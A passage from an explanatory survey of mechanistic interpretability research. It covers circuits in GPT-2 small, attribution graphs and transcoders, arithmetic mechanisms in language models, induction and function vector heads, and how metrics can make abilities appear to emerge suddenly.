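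The S-inhibition heads (S is for subject) then attend from "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and add information from it to the final position. This changes the name movers' queries and therefore where they attend. On average, the name movers put a weight of 0.59 on "Mary". They seem to copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed name vectors directly through a name mover's matrices, the same name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

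The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name "John" and the position of the first "John", but the position matters more. Patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences made it possible to invert each signal separately. Inverting the position signal changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". Inverting the name signal lowered it only to 1.77.

Negative name movers are harder to explain, since they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, because confident mistakes greatly increase the loss.

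The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so it recovered 87% of the performance. Every head contributed at least 1% of the original difference in some setting, which makes the circuit minimal only in a weak sense. The circuit did less well on completeness, which was tested by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model and comparing the results. The gaps were small for random subsets and whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all.

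The circuit also led to a useful prediction. If the model rules out "John" because that name is repeated, repeating "Mary" too should make it favour "John" more often. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the rate at which the model favoured "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about John instead gave a rate of 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

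This was an early case, on a small model and a very regular task. The analysis left the MLP layers running and didn't explain them, although removing every MLP layer after the first destroyed the behaviour. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium found heads with more complicated attention. The task is still used as a test case. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, probably using a stricter measure than Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, which only compares the two names.

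### Backup heads and the choice of ablation

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads compensated, and one negative name mover even started to favor the right answer. Four of the eight backup heads they selected closely resembled name movers, while the others behaved in various ways, including copying the wrong name.

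Ablation can seriously understate a component's importance when other components compensate for its loss. Someone who only knocked out the name movers and looked at the output would conclude that they hardly matter. Path patching largely avoids this problem for direct effects because it freezes the other heads. The completeness test is meant to catch backups that a circuit leaves out, but it works only if researchers happen to try the right subset. Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

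The result also depends on what replaces a knocked-out component. Setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, so the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs at the end of the sentence but removes the information that one of the names is repeated, which an average over the original sentences would have kept. The circuit therefore explains why the model picks "Mary" over "John", but not why it expects a name at all.

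I think this dependence is acceptable if researchers say which contrast they are explaining. A faithfulness score means little without that information, and scores from studies that use different replacements shouldn't be compared.

### Transcoders and replacement models

Whole heads and MLP layers are large units that do many unrelated jobs on different texts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from smaller parts with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, so it gives no account of what an MLP layer does to its input. A transcoder reads the input of the MLP and predicts its output, again through a few active features from a large dictionary. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

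$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature strengths, $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The training loss has the same two parts as an SAE's.

Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding easy prompts where the original was at least 80% confident. Since small errors build up from layer to layer, Ameisen and colleagues make a separate local replacement model for each prompt they study. It keeps the original's attention weights and rescaling factors fixed, and adds an error term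 wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong. The error terms guarantee that its output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. An attribution graph draws these effects as edges:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature, $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight connecting it to the target, and $h_t$ is the target's total input. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature of strength 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature of strength 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2. If the threshold is 4, the target needs both. The full graphs can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the less influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the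 behaviour explained by 20%.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised an association between the words.

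The researchers grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote capitals in general. Both paths lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin". The graph also contains shortcuts, so two-step reasoning is only part of the explanation.

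To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

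The swap is the best evidence, for the same reason as the spider-to-ant swap with the Jacobian lens. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look because the intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The same approach found signs of planning in rhyming poems. At the line break before a line ending in "rabbit", the model's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Changing those features there altered the line's last word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. Such features appeared in about half of the poems investigated.

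### What attribution graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate, without a scored test, that their graphs give satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even in those cases, they say, the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One reason is that error terms affect later features but have no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one example from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% could be traced back to the prompt. The problem is worse with unusual text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what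 led to the refusal.

Fixed attention is a bigger limitation for some tasks. The graph shows what information a head moves, but not why the head attended to that position. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work by changing where other heads attend, so this kind of graph would miss the central step of that circuit too.

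The replacement model may also use different mechanisms from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in the graph with the effect of ablating one of them in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers, so short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

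Researchers outside Anthropic can now build such graphs with a public library. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced the library and connected it to the Neuronpedia website. Researchers have not yet settled on standards for judging the results. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose a common evaluation framework with five dimensions, partly because the field has lacked one.

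The method also works with ordinary MLP neurons in place of transcoders. Neurons did worse in Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons, but those comparisons predate the 2026 studies that gave new reasons to use neurons.

### How models add and subtract

Arithmetic is a useful test because researchers can run a model on every problem in a range and see exactly when each component is active. Even so, studies of arithmetic have produced two accounts that seem to conflict.

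Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. Each operator required only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first operand or to a particular remainder. No single neuron determines that the answer is 158, but together their small contributions give it the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

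Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule applies to, and by less on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems the rule applies to, presumably because the other rules supported the right answer. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

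Their circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, which they describe, a little generously, as 96% of the model's performance. The measure compares the correct answer's logit with the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even when it gives a wrong number the highest logit.

The other account comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). As Ameisen and colleagues summarise it, models represent numbers partly through periodic components, including their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only the corresponding subspaces preserved much of the models' accuracy. This fits a "Clock" algorithm, which adds numbers by rotating around circles, like the weekday circle described earlier. A simple version scores each candidate answer $c$ to $a+b$ as

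$$\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}$$

For 36 + 59, 95 scores 4, 85 scores about 3.81 and 94 scores about 1.12. The short periods determine the last digit, and the period of 100 separates 95 from 85.

Ameisen and colleagues found elements of both accounts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum, using features for answers around 92, while another combines the 6 and the 9 to promote answers ending in 5. Together, they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, changing only the ones digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but the same logic would predict 92, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously.

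The path for the last digit needs an intermediate step. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input from two numbers $x$ and $y$ is a sum, $p(x)+q(y)$. If this sum is positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be positive for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the inputs for the second two pairs add up to the same total as the inputs for the first two. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model first uses features for particular combinations, such as a 6 with a 9, and later features combine those that give the same result.

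The two accounts are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' account and a component with period 2 in the trigonometric account. Many of the heuristics could therefore be built from periodic representations. But neither account is complete. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which don't fit a periodic description, and Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features are only part of the mechanism.

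Researchers still disagree about whether the parts amount to one general algorithm. The evidence is against a clean one, since almost no features in Haiku represent the full answer until the last layers, and the heuristics in Llama 3 are unreliable on some problems. These results may depend on the tokenizer. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as one token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

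### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation. They used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as sequences of logic gates.

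Starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network didn't help, because the researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, at least for up to four tasks.

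These networks are very different from language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit them all, and a richer task should rule out more explanations. A circuit also only had to reproduce the network's output to be counted among the 85. Wang's completeness and minimality tests might reject many of these circuits, since some presumably leave out a redundant part or include an unnecessary one. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

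In a milder example from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their main circuit, so the less complete circuit would rank higher on faithfulness alone.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this, because several can be equally small, and one extra node is a poor reason to reject a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also require researchers to justify what they leave out. They also consider a pragmatic answer, that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps to control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Rival circuits, however, often make different predictions.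 Two circuits that match on ordinary prompts can imply different results when a particular head is removed, which researchers can test.

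## Induction heads and the ability to learn from context

The induction heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects help to signal a repeated name, but induction heads more typically continue a pattern. If a text contains A B C and later A B, an induction head predicts C. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found such heads in transformers of many sizes. They argued that these heads might account for most of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to work with. This was a large claim for a circuit of two heads, because in-context learning also lets users give a model a new task in a prompt without retraining it.

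### How two heads continue a pattern

To predict C after the second B in a sequence such as "B C … B", a model has to find the token that came after the first B. One attention layer is normally not enough, because a head scores each earlier position by the vector there. Before any attention, the vector at C contains nothing about the B that precedes it, so an earlier layer has to add that information.

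A previous-token head does this. From every position, it attends to the one before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. In a later layer, the induction head makes its query from the current token, B, and its keys from the copied identities, so it gives a high score to any position that follows an earlier B. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the induction head's attention from the second B is as follows:

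| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Identity copied from the position before | none | A | B | C | A |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The copying step is simpler. The head's value vector at position 3 encodes the identity of C, and the head's output raises the logit for C. Both steps work for almost any tokens B and C, so the two heads can continue a pattern that never occurred in training.

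Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of another mechanism in GPT-2. In this mechanism, the earlier head attends from the second B to the first and copies the first B's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

Reading a mechanism off the weights is much harder in models with MLP layers, so they define induction heads by behaviour. The test input is a sequence of $n$ random tokens that occurs twice in a row. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and it must raise that token's logit. The usual measure of the attention part is the prefix-matching score,

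$$\text{PS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}a_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

which is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token it should predict. In random text, nothing except the repetition helps with prediction, so a head can't get a high score through grammar or common phrases. But the score doesn't show how a head finds the match, or what else it does on ordinary text.

The two-head description is incomplete even for small models. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. For the previous-token head, the idealised version prevented 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the head would cause. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token prevented about 65% of the increase, and adding matches on the two preceding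 tokens prevented another 10%.

### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the average loss at two places in a text:

$$\text{score}=\bar L_{500}-\bar L_{50}$$

The score is negative when a model predicts the 500th token better than the 50th. The researchers computed it for copies of 34 transformers saved during training, with one to 40 layers. In models with at least two layers, the gap between the losses at the two positions was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the correct token's probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

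Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a small bump there, the only place where the loss began to fall faster instead of levelling off. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions also fit the formation of induction heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier occurrences of the name. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A model that had just acquired induction heads should make this mistake.

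However, the score is an odd measure of how much a model can learn from a prompt. It was nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model predicted tokens better at every position. Olsson and colleagues found that most of the larger models' advantage appears within the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't measure. The mechanism may also change while the score stays constant. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, and a further drop of 0.4 nats later in the text is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point.

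### How strong is the case?

Olsson and colleagues give six arguments and grade them separately for different kinds of model. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score change together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An altered architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
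| Ablating the heads lowers the score | Strong | Medium | None |
| Some heads also match abstract patterns | None | None | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help | Weak | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy |

Ablation gives the strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, removing heads one at a time showed that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In models with MLPs, some in-context learning could come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, which makes the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, but none on the large models, because of the computation required.

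Ablating a head shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint. As Barez and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish that the ability developed because the circuit formed. The altered architecture, called smeared keys, addresses that question. Each head gets an extra trainable number $\alpha$, which mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

$$k_j\leftarrow\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

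If training makes $\sigma(\alpha)$ small, the key at C is mostly the key of the B before it, so a head can find C by looking for B without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, smeared keys should let one-layer models develop it and two-layer models develop it sooner. Both predictions were correct, which is good evidence that the timing depends on the architecture as well as on how much text the model has seen. However, smeared keys would help any mechanism that uses the preceding token, and the published results cover only models with one and two layers.

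The evidence from timing is also much weaker for large models. The researchers saved the small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so around 50 copies fall inside the window. They saved the large models only each time the number of steps doubled. One copy came at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so at most one copy falls inside the window. Two changes a billion tokens apart could therefore look simultaneous.

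Even if induction heads form at exactly the same time as in-context learning improves, both could have a common cause. The researchers suggest that models might learn during this window to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms. Large models have more heads available for the other mechanisms, so induction heads could account for a smaller share of their in-context learning.

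The examples of abstract matching are suggestive, but they are selected cases and don't show how much of the model's in-context learning comes from such heads. When a prompt gave the same sentence in English, French and German, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the next word of a translation. Another head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the line combined a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also pass the random-token test, so a head that copies exact repeats can also match more abstract patterns.

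### Function vector heads

Many prompts call for an answer that doesn't appear in them. For example, exact copying can't complete "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" with "small". The model has to infer that the task is to give opposites, then give the opposite of a new word.

In 2023, two groups of researchers found that certain attention heads carry a compact vector for such a task, called a function vector. Adding it to the model's activations makes the model perform the task without any examples. To identify these heads, researchers average a head's output $\bar a$ over prompts for one task. They then take a prompt $\tilde p$ for the same task in which they have shuffled the example answers, substitute $\bar a$ for the head's output, and measure how much this helps the correct answer $y$:

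$$S_{FV}(a)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores are still related. In most models, the top heads on either measure are around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

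This correlation makes simple ablations misleading. Removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy (the share of correct answers after ten worked examples) more than removing random heads did. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation but left the top function vector heads in place, most of that effect disappeared, and in models above a billion parameters the loss was about the same as from removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

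The pattern was different for Olsson's measure, the gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In the larger models, removing induction heads reduced this gap by more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as model size increased. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because few-shot accuracy and the improvement in loss over a long text measure different abilities. Olsson and colleagues had described both as ways to understand in-context learning and chosen the improvement in loss as the more general one. Their result doesn't extend to few-shot tasks, which are what many people mean by in-context learning.

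The comparison slightly favours function vector heads. Researchers select them for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, but select induction heads for where they attend in random text. This alone makes function vector heads likely to matter more for few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to select the heads and to test them, which rules out heads that help only with the selection tasks but doesn't remove the difference in selection method. That difference doesn't explain why most of the effect of ablating induction heads disappears when a few function vector heads are spared.

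The Pythia checkpoints suggest a connection between induction heads and function vector heads. Induction heads appear earlier in training, and some heads first have a high induction score, which then falls as their function vector score rises. No head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn, but the checkpoints show only the order of these changes. Training might reuse heads that already read from earlier positions even if function vector heads could form without them. A direct test would prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function vector heads still appear.

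### Predicting when the heads form

Olsson's window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens isn't the same for every model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models on web text with different batch sizes $B$ (sequences per step) and context sizes $C$ (tokens per sequence). They took the point at which the best prefix-matching score starts to rise and fitted

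$$U=\frac{T}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}},\qquad N=T\,B^{0.63}C^{0.38},\qquad T=e^{13.26}$$

where $U$ is the number of steps until that point and $N$ is the number of tokens. Doubling the batch reduces the number of steps by about 23%, since each step uses more text. But it increases the number of tokens by about 55%, so the same event looks earlier on one scale and later on the other.

With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts the change at about 0.82 billion tokens, or step 390, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. The original OLMo's first checkpoint, at about 4 billion tokens, is probably too late to show the change, as Aoyama and colleagues note.

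Across 35 models, predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and including model size did not significantly improve the predictions. The models trained for the study have at most 350 million parameters. The larger ones, up to 6.9 billion, are all from Pythia and share one batch size and one context size. The fit is therefore good evidence that model size doesn't matter at those batch and context sizes, but it hardly tests the formula on large models with other settings.

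The formula also matches Olsson's models poorly. They used about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, for which the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, several times earlier than the reported window. Part of the difference may come from their slow learning-rate warm-up, which lasted 1.5 billion tokens. Their context size is also four times the largest used to fit the formula. The two groups also dated different events: one recorded the first rise in a head's score, and the other the main improvement in the whole model's predictions. Still, it would be unwise to treat $T$ as a constant that applies to any training run.

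Forming induction heads sooner also doesn't always improve the model. With 1,024-token contexts, larger batches made the heads form sooner but lowered the model's final loss only up to a batch size of 64. Beyond that, the loss rose again.

### What the training data must contain

Induction heads did not form on web text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. This seems to be due more to the data than to the architecture. In another replication published with Olsson's paper, Tom Lieberum found that models easily learn induction from four-token contexts in an artificial dataset. Short stretches of ordinary text contain few repeated pairs. When Aoyama and colleagues kept the context size fixed and trained on texts with fewer repeated pairs, the heads began to form at about the same time but developed more slowly.

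They then generated semi-artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web text, so that they could set two quantities separately. The frequency $P_A$ is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier A after some A B. The reliability $P_B$ is how often B follows again. In 60 models with 64-token contexts, the boundary between those that formed induction heads and those that didn't was roughly

$$P_B=0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$$

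This requires a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 (0.3 was enough in the experiment) and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01.

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.3, but not when the frequency was 0.3 and the reliability was 0.1, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because a head that copies would be wrong 90% of the time in the second text.

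In a fully synthetic experiment, no head reached a high prefix-matching score unless the next token also depended on the current one, even when repetition was frequent and reliable. Other measures showed partly similar behaviour without this dependence. Near the boundary between conditions where induction heads formed and conditions where they did not, heads formed only in data that grouped tokens into categories and had a few very common tokens and many rare ones, as natural language does.

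These results extend earlier work by Chan and others (2022), which Aoyama and colleagues summarise. Chan's group trained models on sequences of images and labels, where a model could read the right label from the context or store it in its weights. Three properties of the data favoured using the context: examples of a class came in clusters, examples within a class varied, and the classes' membership changed. Most changes to the data that favoured one strategy weakened the other. Only a skewed distribution, with a few common classes and many rare ones, produced models that did both well. A plausible reason is that common labels recur often enough to be worth storing, while rare ones are easier to look up in the context.

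### Three parts that have to work together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied step by step how induction heads form. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on a similar artificial task. Each sequence had two labeled handwritten characters, followed by another character from one of the two classes. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could solve the task only by using the context.

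The model first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%. Several induction heads formed, and their contributions added up. The strongest reached 98% accuracy with the other second-layer heads switched off, but the others reached about the same with only that head switched off. Wang's team had suggested that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but this model was trained without dropout, so redundancy can develop without it.

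Training with only one second-layer head also worked, but it took longer. The extra heads seem to speed up learning even though the finished model doesn't need them.

The researchers then used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed parts of the circuit at their ideal output from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. They identified three parts: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. When they fixed two, the third improved smoothly, so the abrupt change came from learning all three together.

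A simplified version of their mathematical example shows why. Suppose the circuit's strength is the product of three numbers and the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=(1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the slope for $a$ is about 0.01, because improving one part barely helps while the other two are weak. If $b$ and $c$ were instead fixed at 1, the slope would be 0.9. So the three parts grow very slowly at first, and as each one grows, it speeds up the others.

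Singh and colleagues also used clamping to explain why induction heads formed later on some datasets. Adding classes of characters slowed only the learning of matching, and adding labels slowed only the learning of copying. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might likewise delay induction heads in language models, but they didn't test this.

### A simple solution that gets in the way

A simpler use of the context can come first and slow down the better one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied this with artificial sequences of two or three symbols. Each sequence had its own randomly chosen probabilities for which symbol follows which, so the model had to estimate them from the context. For $k$ symbols, the best estimate that $j$ follows $i$ is

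$$\hat P_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ counts how often $j$ has followed $i$ so far and $N_i$ counts how often anything has followed $i$.

After the sequence Y X X Y X X Y, a model that ignores the context gives X a probability of 0.5 of coming next. One that counts symbols gives it about 0.57, because four of the seven are X. One that counts pairs gives it 0.75, because X followed both earlier Ys. The two-layer transformers went through these three strategies in order, switching rapidly to the last. By the time they used the third, they had what Edelman and colleagues call statistical induction heads, which attend to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and so combine all the evidence.

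Counting single symbols seems to delay learning to count pairs. When the researchers changed the training data to make single-symbol counts useless, the models learned to count pairs sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. This is possibly because single-symbol counts already remove part of the loss, so counting pairs reduces it by less. By analyzing a simplified model, the researchers also found that the first layer gets a useful training signal only to the extent that the second is already close to its final form, which agrees with the slow start in Singh's experiments.

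Real text offers many more partial solutions than this task. Barez and colleagues describe a similar order in language models, which rely on general token frequencies before they benefit from repeated pairs. But those frequencies come from the training data as a whole, and the experiments with two or three symbols can't show whether relying on them delays induction heads in the same way.

### In-context learning that fades

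Models can also lose in-context learning. Singh and others found in 2023 that it can appear and then disappear with long training, and the 2024 experiment by Singh and colleagues partly followed up that finding. The loss seems to be possible when several strategies can solve the same task. For example, if the labels stay the same throughout training, a model may first read them from the context and later store them in its weights. The 2024 experiment changed the labels in every sequence so that the model couldn't rely on stored ones, which means it can't explain why in-context learning fades. The researchers hoped their three-part account of the circuit would eventually help explain it.

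Language models differ from these small networks because new documents keep introducing names and phrases that the weights can't have stored. In the models Olsson et al. trained, the in-context learning score stayed roughly constant after the window in which it formed. Individual heads can still change, however. In the Pythia checkpoints Yin and Steinhardt studied, some heads lost much of their induction score as they began to produce function vectors. A researcher who tracked only those heads' induction scores might conclude that the model was losing its ability to learn from context, even though the heads were becoming more useful for few-shot tasks.

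## Sudden improvements and the gradual changes beneath them

In the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved within the same 2.5 billion tokens of training. Researchers call such an event a phase transition, meaning a qualitative change in a model's behaviour or internal structure within a short stretch of training. Barez and colleagues use the term without assuming that behaviour and internal structure change at the same time, or that either changes all at once.

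Researchers who report a sudden improvement may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A score may have jumped, such as the share of sums a model gets exactly right. The loss may have dropped sharply on some examples, even if the average loss fell smoothly. Or the network may have reorganised internally, for instance by replacing memorised answers with a general method.

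### How a score can jump on its own

Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the model's exact-match accuracy is $p^{10}$.

| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
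| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

Per-token accuracy rises in equal steps, but the first step raises the exact-match score by half a percentage point and the last raises it by 65 points. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would usually score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this argument against a well-known claim in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). That paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer's team tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but when they scored the same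 outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those metrics. They tested the idea more directly by rescoring Google's LaMDA models on the same multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

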